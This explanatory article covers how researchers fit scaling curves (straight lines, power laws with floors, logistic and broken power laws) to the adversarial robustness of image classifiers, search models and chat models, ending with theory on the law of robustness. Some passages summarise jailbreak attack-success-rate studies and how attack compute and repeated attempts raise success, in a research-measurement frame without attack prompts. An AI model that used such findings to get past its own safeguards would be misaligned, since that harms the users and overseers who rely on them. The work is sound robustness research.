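# Fitting scaling curves to the robustness of AI models, and what a handful of models can show

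## Robustness measures, model size and scaling laws

A robustness scaling curve relates the size of AI models to how easily they fail under attack. To produce one, researchers take several versions of a model, from small to large, attack each in the same way, record how often the attack works and fit a curve to the results. Some then extend the curve past the largest model they tested to forecast how robust a bigger one would be. The method comes from studies of how well language models predict text, where some such forecasts have been very accurate. Robustness is harder to measure than text prediction, and researchers often have results from only a handful of model sizes.

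### What robustness means

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a US government taxonomy of attacks on AI, uses "robustness" for a system's ability to withstand attacks on its security and privacy. It separates predictive AI from generative AI, and the two need different measurements. A classifier, which is predictive, gives each input one label from a fixed list, such as "spam" or "not spam", and the label is right or wrong. A chat model writes free text, so a person or another program has to decide whether a reply counts as a failure.

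The usual attack on a classifier is a small change to its input. *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) calls a network locally robust at an input x, with true label y, if it gives the label y to every input within a distance ε of x. An input within that distance that gets a different label is an adversarial example. For images, a common measure of distance is the largest change to any single pixel. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) sets the limit at 8/255, or about 3% of the range from darkest to brightest.

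Robust accuracy scores a whole model on this property. It is the share of inputs that a classifier still labels correctly when an attacker may alter them within the stated limit. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues, 2023) requires the label to be correct for all possible changes within the limit. Nobody can try them all, so researchers run a strong attack and count the inputs that the model still labels correctly. The result is an upper bound, because a better attack might cause errors on some of those inputs. Bartoldson and colleagues note that one common attack gives accuracies about 1% higher than AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that takes more compute. When they wrote, the best ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, was close to 100%, while the best robust accuracy before their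 work was 71%.

Robustness can also be measured by the safe radius, the largest disturbance a model tolerates at a given input before its decision changes. Computing it exactly is intractable for real networks, as Kwiatkowska and Zhang explain, but it can be bounded. A proof that no adversarial example lies within some distance of the input gives a lower bound, and the distance to any adversarial example an attacker finds gives an upper bound. *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2018) suggests averaging robustness over the test data to describe a whole network. Leaving aside inputs exactly on the boundary, robust accuracy at a limit ε is the share of inputs that the model labels correctly and whose safe radius is larger than ε.

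The standard robustness measure for chat models is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack attempts on a fixed set of prompts that make the model fail. Each attempt is a request the model should refuse, often in altered form, and a "judge", usually another language model, decides whether the reply complied. For example, in *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?*, Pal (2026) sent twelve models the same 400 altered requests and reported the share that the judge marked as successes for each model.

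ASR can also be used for classifiers. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) counts only the inputs that the model labelled correctly before the attack, and reports the share of those it gets wrong afterwards. Otherwise a mistake might come from lack of ability rather than the attack. A classifier with 95% ordinary accuracy and an ASR of 20% therefore has a robust accuracy of 0.95 × 0.80, or 76%. The paper applies the same rule to chat models, scoring only the questions a model refused before the attack, whereas Pal divides by all 400 prompts, so two published ASRs may have different denominators.

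### Model families and what "size" stands for

A comparison across sizes is informative only if little else changes. Researchers therefore prefer to compare models within a family, a set of models of different sizes that a developer releases together and trains in nearly the same way. Howe and colleagues used two families. Pythia has ten models, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same public collection of about 300 billion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Qwen2.5 has seven, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, trained on 18 trillion tokens that its developer did not release. The Llama "family" in Pal's study is less uniform, because it combines two small models from one generation with a 70-billion-parameter model from another.

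Size means the number of parameters, N: the adjustable numbers that training sets. This convention has an empirical basis. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that the accuracy of a language model's predictions depends strongly on N and only weakly on the model's shape. With N held fixed, they could vary the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 and change the result by only a few percent. (They left out the parameters that convert tokens into numbers and back, because the trend came out cleaner without them.)

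Parameter count is a poorer guide for some newer designs. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only part of the network. Mixtral-8x7B, which Pal tested, has 47 billion parameters but uses about 13 billion per token. Many commercial models have parameter counts known only to the companies that made them, so Pal had to leave the two Gemini models off the plots against size.

Larger models also take more computation to train. Kaplan and colleagues estimate the cost at about 6N arithmetic operations per training token, so a model with N parameters and D training tokens needs roughly

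C ≈ 6ND

operations. Even in a family like Pythia, where D is the same throughout, the largest model therefore took some 850 times as much computation as the smallest. Many developers increase D along with N as well, for reasons that the next studies explain. A graph of robustness against "size" is then a graph against size, data and computation together. Holding the data fixed does not remove the difficulty, either: Pythia's smallest model saw about 21,000 tokens per parameter and its largest about 25, so the small models had far more practice relative to their capacity.

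### Scaling laws for loss

A language model learns by predicting the next token, and its loss measures how badly it predicts. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over all positions in a test text, so a lower loss means better predictions. *(Mis)Fitting*, a survey of scaling-law research (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025), mentions regular relations between error and scale in studies going back to 2001, but the paper by Kaplan and colleagues made the subject central to AI.

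They trained models with as few as 768 and as many as 1.5 billion parameters and found that, given enough data, the loss followed

L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076, with N_c ≈ 8.8 × 10¹³.

This is a power law, a curve of the form y = aN^b, with exponent b = −0.076. Doubling the number of parameters N multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or 0.95, and a tenfold increase multiplies it by 0.84, from any starting size. Kaplan and colleagues saw no departure from the trend at the upper end of their range, though they noted that it must flatten before the loss reaches zero.

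Power laws are easy to recognise because they become straight lines when both axes are logarithmic. Taking logarithms of y = aN^b gives log y = log a + b log N, which is the equation of a line with slope b. Here is an invented family of four models whose ASR follows a power law exactly:

| Parameters | log₁₀ N | ASR | log₁₀ ASR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 million | 8 | 40% | −0.40 |
| 1 billion | 9 | 20% | −0.70 |
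| 10 billion | 10 | 10% | −1.00 |
| 100 billion | 11 | 5% | −1.30 |

On ordinary axes, the ASR falls by 20 percentage points, then 10, then 5, and the curve seems to level off. On logarithmic axes, each tenfold increase in model size lowers the base-10 logarithm of the ASR by 0.30, so the four points lie on a line whose slope, −0.30, is the exponent.

Within the measured range, the line gives an ASR of about 14% for a model with 3 billion parameters, and measurements on both sides support this estimate. Extending the line by a factor of ten in model size gives an ASR of 2.5% for a model with a trillion parameters. This is extrapolation, the use of a fitted curve outside the range of the data behind it. It also assumes that the same rule continues to hold, which the table cannot confirm.

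Scaling fits can go wrong even for loss. Kaplan and colleagues concluded from their fits that a developer with ten times the computation should make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times the data. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models, of up to 16 billion parameters, and concluded that size and data should grow in equal proportion, by about 3.2 times each for the same increase in computation. They traced part of the disagreement to the training schedule, which Kaplan and colleagues had kept the same for all models. They also pointed to the range of sizes, since many of the earlier models had fewer than 100 million parameters and the trend that had looked straight curved slightly at larger scales.

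Hoffmann and colleagues then tested their own forecast. Their fit implied that Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, was about four times too large for the computation used to train it. With the same amount of computation, they trained Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and four times the data, and it beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks. Later forecasts of loss have been even more precise. According to FriendliAI's *About Delphi*, a page on a suite of open language models, the developers registered a forecast before training a model with 25 billion parameters and came within 0.2% of its final loss. The smaller models behind the forecast had used 300 times less computation. So loss can be extrapolated to much larger training runs when the models come from one careful recipe. But Li and colleagues surveyed 51 papers and found no consensus on how far it is safe to extrapolate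 in general. Among the papers that reported how many data points they fitted, the number ranged from four to several hundred.

### Carrying the method over to robustness

After these results, the natural next question was whether robustness also follows a scaling law. Howe, Zając and colleagues (2024), in *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?*, argued that one cannot assume it does, because some behaviours get worse with size. For example, larger models more often gave wrong answers to questions about common misconceptions. Robustness had to be measured separately, and measurements on language models have since shown that size alone does not reliably improve it. In image classification, Bartoldson and colleagues directly adapted the fitting procedures of Hoffmann and colleagues.

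A trustworthy forecast would help developers estimate what a given level of robustness will cost, which is the stated purpose of Debenedetti and colleagues' curves. People who design defences could use it to see which ones gain most from a larger model. Those who plan safety research may have the most at stake. Howe and colleagues hope to learn which weaknesses will go away "by default" as models grow, so that researchers can focus on those that need new methods. If a wrong forecast led them to expect scale to remove a weakness, they would leave it unattended. Forecasts for smaller models matter too, since, as Pal points out, many teams have limited hardware and deploy smaller models than they would like.

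Unlike loss, ASR is limited to the range from 0 to 1, so a power law fitted to it can predict impossible values. Extending the line in the table to smaller models gives an ASR of 80% at 10 million parameters and 160% at one million. ASR also stops distinguishing between models near either end of its range. Two models that an attack defeats every time both score 100%, even if one took far more effort to break.

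ASR also depends on the attack, the number of attempts, the set of prompts and the judge, whereas the loss on a fixed text depends only on the model and the text. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the number of attempts alone can matter. If a prompt has a 1% chance of success on each try, an attacker who can try it 392 times, as one published method did, has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. The choice of attack can also change the apparent effect of model size. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) measured how much computation attacks needed against Qwen2.5 models. Going from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters multiplied the computation needed by 19.8 for one attack but only by 2.7 for another, so curves fitted to the two attacks would give very different forecasts for the same models.

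Chat-model tests also put far less data behind each point on the curve. Kaplan and colleagues set aside 660 million tokens for testing, and each contributes a graded value to the average, so a small improvement in the model shows up as a small drop in loss. *HarmBench* (2024), a widely used test set for chat models, contains 510 harmful behaviours, and each attempt usually counts only as a success or a failure. With 400 prompts and an ASR near 50%, Pal reports a 95% interval of about 5 percentage points either way.

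This kind of noise also affects forecasts. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) fitted scaling laws to small language models and used them to predict the scores of a 13-billion-parameter model on 30 ordinary ability tests. The predictions tended to be worse on tests where the large model's score varied more over the last stages of its training (a correlation of 0.65). Switching from the share of correct answers to a loss-like measure generally reduced the error. Although these were not attack tests, ASR is also a share of pass-or-fail results, usually from fewer questions.

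## The curves fitted to robustness trends

To turn ASR measurements into a trend, a researcher chooses a type of curve and has a computer adjust its free constants until the curve passes as close as possible to the points. Several types can look almost the same within the measured range, but they often differ greatly outside it. The table lists six types. In it, the ASR is a fraction y between 0 and 1 that falls as the number of parameters N grows, so the slope or exponent b is negative.

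| Curve | Formula | Free constants | Value at infinite size | Can it leave the range 0 to 1? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Straight line in log N | y = a + b log₁₀ N | 2 | Minus infinity | Yes, at both ends |
| Power law | y = aN^b | 2 | 0 | Yes, above 1 for small models |
| Power law plus floor | y = c + aN^b | 3 | c | Yes, above 1 for small models, and below 0 if the fitted c is negative |
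| Inverse square root | y = c + a/√N | 2 | c | As for the power law plus floor |
| Logistic | ln(y/(1−y)) = a + b log₁₀ N | 2 | 0 | No |
| Broken power law, one break | y = c + aN^(b₁) · (1 + (N/d)^(1/f))^((b₂−b₁)f) | 6, and 3 more for each further break | c, if b₂ is negative | Yes |

When larger models are easier to attack, b is positive, so the straight line and the power law rise without limit, while the logistic approaches 1.

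### A straight line in log N

On a straight line in log N, every tenfold increase in size changes the ASR by the same number of percentage points. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, fitted such a line to 36 image classifiers with between 20 million and 2.9 billion parameters. The classifiers came from many families and differed in architecture and training method. The researchers altered the test images in six broad ways, such as shifting the colours or laying a geometric pattern over the picture, and averaged the ASR over the six. With the ASR in percent, they obtained

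ASR = −13.39 log₁₀(N) + 141.18.

The formula gives 34% for a model with 100 million parameters, 21% for one with a billion and 7% for one with 10 billion. For 100 billion parameters it gives −6%, which is impossible. The line crosses zero where log₁₀ N = 141.18/13.39, or 10.54, which corresponds to about 35 billion parameters. That is only 12 times the size of the largest model in the study. (At the other end, the line passes 100% for models with fewer than about 1,200 parameters, which has no practical importance.)

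Zimmerli and colleagues say that the logarithm suggests small returns to scale. The returns per added parameter do shrink: going from 1 to 2 billion parameters lowers the ASR by 4 points, and the next 4 points take another 2 billion. But the curve never levels off on a logarithmic axis. It drops 13.4 points with every tenfold increase in parameters and eventually falls below zero, which an ASR cannot do, so the real trend has to bend somewhere before 35 billion parameters.

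The line also predicts the ASR of individual models poorly. It gives 20% for DINOv2-G, which has 1.14 billion parameters, but the measured value was 10.3%, the lowest in the study. For Swinv2-L-384, which has 198 million parameters, it gives 30%, but the measured value was 16.8%. That 13-point gap is as large as the drop the line predicts for a tenfold increase in model size.

Larger models in the study also tended to have more training data (the correlation was 0.59), so Zimmerli and colleagues fitted a second formula with both quantities:

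ASR = −0.46 log₁₀(training images) − 12.53 log₁₀(N) + 137.67.

The coefficient for data was −3.16 in the fit to data alone, so most of data's apparent effect disappears once the formula includes model size. The coefficient for size hardly changes, and the problem with the forecast remains. For a model trained on 22 billion images, about the most in the study, the second formula reaches zero at roughly 40 billion parameters.

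### Power laws, with and without a floor

A pure power law always predicts an ASR above zero, because each tenfold increase in scale multiplies the ASR by the same positive factor. Fitting the power law as a straight line on logarithmic axes changes how much each measurement counts. An error of one percentage point has eight times as much effect at an ASR of 5% as at 40%. An ASR of exactly zero has no logarithm, so the researcher must drop or adjust it.

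The choice between fitting a power law to robust accuracy and fitting it to robust error (one minus robust accuracy) also matters. Robust accuracy rises as models improve, and a rising power law must eventually pass 100%. A power law fitted to the error approaches zero instead, so its predictions for large models stay within the possible range.

Perfect robustness may be unattainable, however, so many researchers add a constant, the floor, which the curve approaches as models grow. In *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022) trace the power law plus a constant to a 1994 paper by Corinna Cortes and colleagues, who used it to relate a neural network's test error to the amount of training data. A floor can come from the test as well as the models. If a judge wrongly marks 2% of refusals as compliance, even a model that always refuses will have an ASR of 2%.

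The floor matters more as models grow, because the rest of the formula shrinks and the floor does not. In the invented family below, the floor is 4%, and the part of the ASR above it halves with every tenfold increase in size. The last column gives the values of a pure power law drawn through the first and fourth models by someone unaware of the floor.

| Parameters | ASR with a 4% floor | Power law without a floor |
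| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 million | 40% | 40% |
| 1 billion | 22% | 23.9% |
| 10 billion | 13% | 14.2% |
| 100 billion | 8.5% | 8.5% |
| 1 trillion | 6.3% | 5.1% |
| 10 trillion | 5.1% | 3.0% |
| No limit | 4% | 0% |

If the researcher had tested only the first four models, the measurements could not have separated the two curves. The two columns differ by at most 2 points for those models, while a test with 400 prompts has a 95% interval of about 4 points either way at an ASR of 22%. Yet the choice of curve determines whether a developer can reach any target by making the model larger or cannot get below 4% at any size.

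Measuring the floor directly would require models so large that their ASR was almost entirely the floor. In this family, the ASR exceeds the floor by more than one percentage point until models reach about 15 trillion parameters. With smaller models, a researcher has to infer the floor from a slight bend in the points on logarithmic axes, and noise can hide or create a bend that small. Changes in the fitted constants can also offset one another, so a high floor with a steep exponent can fit about as well as a low floor with a shallow exponent.

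### Nineteen sizes of search model

Research on search engines offers a case with many more points than usual. A dense retrieval model turns queries and documents into lists of numbers and ranks the documents by how well their numbers match those of the query. Fang, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws For Dense Retrieval*, studied the ordinary performance of such models, using versions of Google's language model BERT with 0.5 to 82 million parameters. Common search scores change only when two documents swap places, so the researchers used a smoother measure called contrastive entropy. It is a loss that shows how well the model picks out a relevant passage from among 256 random others. They fitted

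L(N) = (A/N)^α + δ,

a power law plus a floor δ. The exponent α came out at 0.53 on both an English and a Chinese dataset, with floors of 0.04 and 0.14. Fang and colleagues attribute the floor to the human labels: annotators miss some relevant passages and disagree about others, so no model can match them perfectly.

In *On the Scaling of Robustness and Effectiveness in Dense Retrieval*, Liu, de Rijke and colleagues (2025) applied the same formula to robustness. They trained BERT models of 19 sizes on one English dataset and measured the loss on 18 datasets from other search tasks. The results followed the curve smoothly. A parallel experiment with Chinese models gave a floor of 0.96 on unfamiliar tasks, compared with 0.07 on the task the models had trained for. Liu and colleagues suspect that the higher floors for robustness come from uneven labelling across the datasets, which would make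 the floors a property of the benchmark.

The paper calls its formula "log-linear" and its result a power law. These descriptions are consistent because subtracting the floor δ from the loss leaves a pure power law, which is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. "Log-linear" could also describe the formula of Zimmerli and colleagues, which has no floor and is straight when only the size axis is logarithmic. Readers therefore have to check the equation to know what the curve does for large models.

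Liu and colleagues also tested attacks that replace words in a document with synonyms to move it up the ranking. For models with ordinary training, the loss under attack improved with size overall but varied too much to fit a curve. After adversarial training, in which the models learn from attacked examples, the formula did fit, with an exponent of 1.14 and a floor of 0.22. The curve accounted for about 91% of the variation in the measurements (R² = 0.908).

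This curve's exponent is so steep that the curve nearly reaches its floor within the measured range. At 82 million parameters, the power-law part contributes only 0.004 to a loss of 0.224. This makes the floor much easier to estimate than in the invented family above, provided the trend does not change for larger models.

Using nineteen sizes helps to average out noise and reveal a bend, but it does not extend the range. The models cover 2.2 decades, and all have fewer than 0.1 billion parameters. Liu and colleagues nevertheless estimated that improving a 7-billion-parameter search model by 10% in both robustness and ordinary performance would take ten times the training data and a model with 175 billion parameters, about 2,100 times the size of the largest BERT model in the fit. On the curve for adversarially trained models, the loss at 7 billion parameters is already within 0.0001 of the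 floor, so the whole 10% reduction would have to come from the added data.

A floor may also not show over this range. *Scaling Laws For Data-Constrained Dense Retrieval* (2026) reports results for BERT models from the smallest size to BERT-Base, the largest that Liu and colleagues used. With a different error measure, the points formed roughly straight, parallel lines on logarithmic axes, one for each amount of training data. A floor that made up much of the error would have bent those lines.

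### Fixing the exponent at one half

Some researchers set the exponent in advance instead of estimating it. The curve y = c + a/√N is a power law plus floor with b fixed at −1/2, a value for which there are theoretical arguments. This leaves two constants, which can be fitted by plotting the ASR against 1/√N and drawing the best straight line. The floor is the value where the line meets the vertical axis. With three model sizes, one measurement is left over to check the fit. A curve with a free exponent has three constants and can usually pass through three points exactly, even if it is the wrong type of curve.

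Fixing the exponent leaves one fewer parameter to fit, but it also fixes how fast the curve approaches its floor. With an exponent of one half, a model 100 times larger is always ten times closer to the floor, whatever the data look like. The fit can then match a slower decline only by moving the floor.

The invented family with the 4% floor shows how large the effect can be. Its true exponent is −0.30. An ordinary least-squares fit of c + a/√N to the four models up to 100 billion parameters puts the floor at 9.6%, which is higher than the 8.5% ASR of the largest model. Yet the curve is within 2.6 percentage points of every point, and every miss is within the 95% interval of a 400-prompt test. Fixing the exponent at −1/4 instead of −1/2 gives an estimated floor of 1.0%. The two estimates differ by a factor of nearly ten, entirely because of the exponent the researcher chose before looking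 at the data.

When researchers let the fit determine the exponent, they get very different values. Fang and colleagues found 0.53, which is close to one half, but adversarially trained search models gave 1.14, and Kaplan and colleagues found 0.076 for language-model loss. All three exponents describe losses, so they don't tell us what the exponent for an ASR should be. Fixing the exponent at one half narrows the error margin around the fitted floor. This is a real gain in precision if the researcher has good independent grounds for that value. Otherwise, the narrow margin is misleading because it leaves out the uncertainty about the exponent.

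### The logistic curve

A logistic curve always keeps the ASR between 0 and 1. To fit one, the researcher fits a straight line to the log-odds of the ASR rather than to the ASR itself. For an ASR of y, the odds are y/(1−y), the ratio of successes to failures, so an ASR of 50% has odds of 1 and an ASR of 90% has odds of 9. Odds range from zero to infinity, so their logarithm can take any value, and every point on the line converts back to a valid ASR.

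Howe and colleagues worked out what such a line implies for attack compute, the amount of computation an attacker spends. Call the success rate ρ and the compute κ, and suppose that the log-odds follow a straight line in log κ:

log₁₀(ρ/(1−ρ)) = a log₁₀ κ + b.

Raising 10 to the power of each side turns this into a statement about the odds, ρ/(1−ρ) = 10^b κ^a. Solving for the success and failure rates gives

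ρ = 10^b κ^a / (1 + 10^b κ^a) and 1 − ρ = 1 / (1 + 10^b κ^a).

When success is rare, 10^b κ^a is much smaller than 1, so the denominator is close to 1. The success rate ρ is then approximately 10^b κ^a, a power law in κ with exponent a. When success is nearly certain, 10^b κ^a is much larger than 1, so the 1 in the denominator hardly matters. The failure rate is then approximately 10^(−b) κ^(−a), a power law in κ with exponent −a.

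For example, if a = 0.5, an attacker who uses 100 times as much compute multiplies the odds by ten.

| Compute (relative) | Odds | Success rate | Failure rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 0.01 | 1.0% | 99.0% |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 9.1% | 90.9% |
| 1 million | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 100 million | 10 | 90.9% | 9.1% |
| 10 billion | 100 | 99.0% | 1.0% |

The success rate grows about tenfold at each step in the first rows, and the failure rate shrinks about tenfold at each step in the last rows. In the middle rows, the success rate rises fast but can no longer grow tenfold because it is approaching 100%.

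The same algebra applies to model size if N replaces κ and the slope is negative. For very large models, the ASR falls towards zero as a power law, so a logistic forecast, like a pure power law, has no floor above zero. In the middle of its range, the logistic is close to a straight line in log N because its steepness changes little. The steepness is proportional to y(1−y), where y is the ASR, and this product is 0.25 at an ASR of 50% and 0.21 at 30% or 70%.

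This explains how the line Zimmerli and colleagues fitted could match their models fairly well and still give an impossible forecast. A logistic curve drawn through the line's values for the smallest and largest models, 43% and 14%, stays within 2.5 percentage points of the line at every size in between. At 35 billion parameters, where the line reaches zero, the logistic curve gives 7%.

Howe and colleagues found that attack success rose smoothly as attackers spent more compute against a given model. Success against models of different sizes was much less regular, so the logistic has weaker support there. They also fitted a second set of lines to show how the slope for attack compute changes with model size, but warned that "the fits can be deceiving". When Qwen2.5 models judged which of two conversations was more harmless, larger models appeared to resist extra attack compute better, but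 the fitted line showed the opposite.

An ASR of exactly 0 or 100% also causes trouble, because its log-odds are infinite. Howe and colleagues used different attack strengths for different tasks to keep results from clustering at either extreme. A researcher can also fit the curve directly to the counts of successes and failures, which works even when one of the counts is zero. A curve with a floor requires a more general formula. Caballero and colleagues describe one by Ibrahim Alabdulmohsin and colleagues that has separate constants for the worst and best possible performance. It becomes the ordinary logistic when those constants are 1 and 0 and a further exponent is 1.

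### Broken power laws

Each curve described so far can only fall or only rise. Caballero and colleagues wanted a formula for trends that change speed or even reverse. In double descent, for example, test performance gets worse for a while as the model grows, then improves again. They adopted the smoothly broken power law, which astrophysicists already used, and called their version a broken neural scaling law. On logarithmic axes, it consists of nearly straight segments joined by smooth bends, or breaks.

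The formula in the first table has one break, at size d. When N is far below d, the term (N/d)^(1/f) is close to zero and the large bracket is close to 1, so the formula reduces to a power law plus floor with exponent b₁. When N is far above d, that term dominates the bracket. Raising the bracket to the power (b₂−b₁)f then gives roughly (N/d)^(b₂−b₁), and multiplying this by N^(b₁) leaves a power law with exponent b₂. A smaller f makes the break sharper. If b₁ is −0.1 and b₂ is −0.4, each tenfold increase in N reduces the part of the ASR above the floor by 21% before the break and by 60% after it. If b₂ is positive instead, the ASR falls at first and then rises. With no breaks, the formula is the power law plus floor.

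*Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) uses a simpler curve for loss, the sum of two power laws and a floor, with five constants. When both power laws have positive coefficients and decrease with scale, the steeper one dominates at small scales and the shallower one at large scales. Such a sum can describe progress that slows down, but not a reversal.

With enough breaks, a broken power law can match almost any smooth curve, so extrapolation is a better test than closeness of fit. Caballero and colleagues fitted five types of curve to the smaller scales of many published trends, measuring scale by the amount of training data, and compared their forecasts at larger scales. The broken power law was the most accurate on 69% of image tasks and 75% of language tasks, while no other curve was best on more than 14% of either. They also show an accurate extrapolation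 for image classifiers under attack, using the computation needed to process one image as a proxy for model size. These results come from single best-fitting curves, and *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) points out that such extrapolations remain inherently uncertain, even with flexible formulas.

The main obstacle for robustness studies is the number of constants. To choose the number of breaks, Caballero and colleagues suggest setting aside the largest few models available for fitting, fitting curves with different numbers of breaks to the rest, and keeping the number that best predicts the models set aside. A study with five model sizes cannot do this, because even a single break requires six constants. Caballero and colleagues also found that results vary more between training runs when the horizontal axis is the number of parameters than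 when it is, for example, the amount of data. They fitted curves to published scores for the seven smaller sizes of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and predicted the scores of the largest, which was more than ten times bigger than the next. This worked for some tasks, but they report that for many others the curve would have needed considerably more than seven points.

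## The theory behind square-root fits

The best-known argument for the exponent in y = c + a/√N is a theorem about networks that fit noisy data. That theorem contains the square root of the number of parameters, while a 2026 theorem about language models that learn from examples in their prompt contains the square root of a different quantity.

### The Lipschitz constant

The Lipschitz constant of a function f is the most its output can change per unit of change in its input. It is the smallest number L for which

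|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

holds for every pair of inputs x and x′. Suppose a classifier computes a score and chooses one label if the score is positive and the other if it is negative. At an input with a score of 0.6, a classifier with L = 2 cannot change its label unless an attacker moves the input by at least 0.3. With L = 20, the guaranteed distance is only 0.03.

The true safe radius may be much larger than this, because L is the steepest slope anywhere and the function may be nearly flat around a given input. A small L therefore guarantees robustness, but a model with a large L may also be robust.

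### The universal law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, considered a model with p parameters and n training examples. Each example has d input numbers and a label between −1 and 1. The labels contain noise, a part that nobody could predict from the input, such as annotators' mistakes. If the noise has variance σ², even a perfect rule has a mean squared error of about σ². A model whose training error is lower, say σ² − η, must have memorised some of the noise. Bubeck and Sellke proved that, with high probability, every such model has

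L ≥ C · (η/σ) · √(nd/p),

where C is a constant and the formula leaves out logarithmic factors. Fitting n points takes roughly n parameters, but fitting them smoothly (with L around 1) takes roughly nd.

The main assumption is isoperimetry, which means that smooth functions of the inputs rarely stray far from their average. Formally, for any bounded function with Lipschitz constant L and any t ≥ 0,

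P(|f(x) − average of f| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−dt²/(2KL²)),

with a constant K that describes the data. Gaussian inputs whose coordinates each have variance 1/d satisfy this with K = 1. In 784 dimensions, a function with L = 1 then differs from its average by 0.5 or more with a probability below 10⁻⁴². For L = 10 the formula allows a probability of 75%.

The proof counts how many sets of random labels smooth functions can fit. To fit random labels of +1 and −1, a function chosen before seeing the data must be near +1 at about half of the inputs and near −1 at the others. Its average cannot be close to both values, so for one of the two labels it must be about 1 away from its average. Isoperimetry limits the probability of such a deviation to roughly exp(−d/L²) at a single input and roughly exp(−nd/L²) for all n inputs together.

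Rounding each of a network's p parameters to a fine grid leaves only about exp(p) possible functions, again leaving out a logarithm. The probability that any of these fits the labels is at most about exp(p − nd/L²). This is negligible unless p is at least nd/L², which rearranges to L ≥ √(nd/p).

The exponent of one half comes from the squares in the isoperimetry formula. If the probability fell only as exp(−√d·t/L), the same counting would give L ≥ n√d/p, with an exponent of one. Bubeck and Sellke mention this weaker law for data that satisfy only a Poincaré inequality, a milder condition.

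They also show that the bound cannot be much improved. Placing a smooth bump of the right height around each training point fits all the labels with a constant L and n(d + 1) parameters. With fewer parameters, projecting the inputs onto p/n dimensions first gives an L of order √(nd/p). Some functions therefore follow the square-root curve, but this does not show whether trained networks do.

Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits with 784 pixels each. The relevant dimension is probably far below 784, because most combinations of pixels do not look like digits. Bubeck and Sellke considered values between 15 and 150. The table gives √(nd/p) without the constant, the noise factor or the logarithms.

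| Parameters | d = 15 | d = 150 | d = 784 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60,000 | 3.9 | 12.2 | 28.0 |
| 200,000 | 2.1 | 6.7 | 15.3 |
| 3 million | 0.5 | 1.7 | 4.0 |
| 47 million | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.0 |

In experiments that Aleksander Madry and colleagues published in 2018, robust accuracy on MNIST jumped from about 10% to about 90% at roughly 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at 3 million. The law requires nd parameters, which is 1 to 10 million for MNIST. Bubeck and Sellke call the comparison "highly speculative", but the law's prediction is closer to these results than that of the classical rule of one parameter per equation.

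For ImageNet, with 14 million larger photographs, they estimate that a robust network needs 10 to 100 billion parameters, when robustly trained networks had 0.1 to 1 billion. This assumes the dimension is about a hundredth of the pixel count. They also cite an estimate that ImageNet's dimension is only about 40. With that value, nd is 560 million, and those networks were already large enough.

The level of the curve therefore depends on a dimension that nobody knows well. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) gives a version of the law with explicit constants, but they multiply the square root by at most 1/512. For Gaussian-like data, this reduces the 28.0 in the table to 0.05 or less, which is too small to constrain any real network. A curve fitter can therefore take only the exponent from the theorem.

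### How later work changed the assumptions

Real data may not satisfy isoperimetry. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2023) drops the assumption and requires only that the inputs lie in a bounded region. The resulting bound is of order √(n/p). It has the same exponent of p, one half, but lacks the factor d, so it no longer rules out a smooth fit with about n parameters. Wu and colleagues find this consistent with practice, since networks with 10 to 100 million parameters can robustly fit ImageNet's 10 million or so images. They stress that having enough parameters is necessary but not sufficient for a smooth fit.

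They also prove a lower bound of order n^(1/d) that holds for any number of parameters. It matters only when the dataset is enormous relative to the dimension. Ignoring constants, the bound for MNIST is 2.1 if the dimension is 15 and 1.01 if it is 784.

Peter kept the factor d while weakening isoperimetry. His result covers log-concave data, which means that the logarithm of the probability density is a concave function. Gaussian data qualify, but so do data with a Laplace distribution, whose tails are too heavy for isoperimetry. The same square-root law holds as long as Q, which is roughly p times a logarithm, is at most 61n. (For log-concave data in general, the published mathematics costs a further factor of √(log d), which a proof announced in October 2026 removes.)

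When Q is much larger than n, the guaranteed bound shrinks by a factor of about √(n/Q), so it falls as 1/Q, with an exponent of one. Peter constructed an example that actually loses this factor, but only for Q above 2²⁸n and in a space of enormous dimension. What happens between 61n and 2²⁸n is unknown. This matters for curve fitting because a smooth fit needs p to be about nd. In high dimensions that is well above 61n, where no proof supports an exponent of one half for this kind of data.

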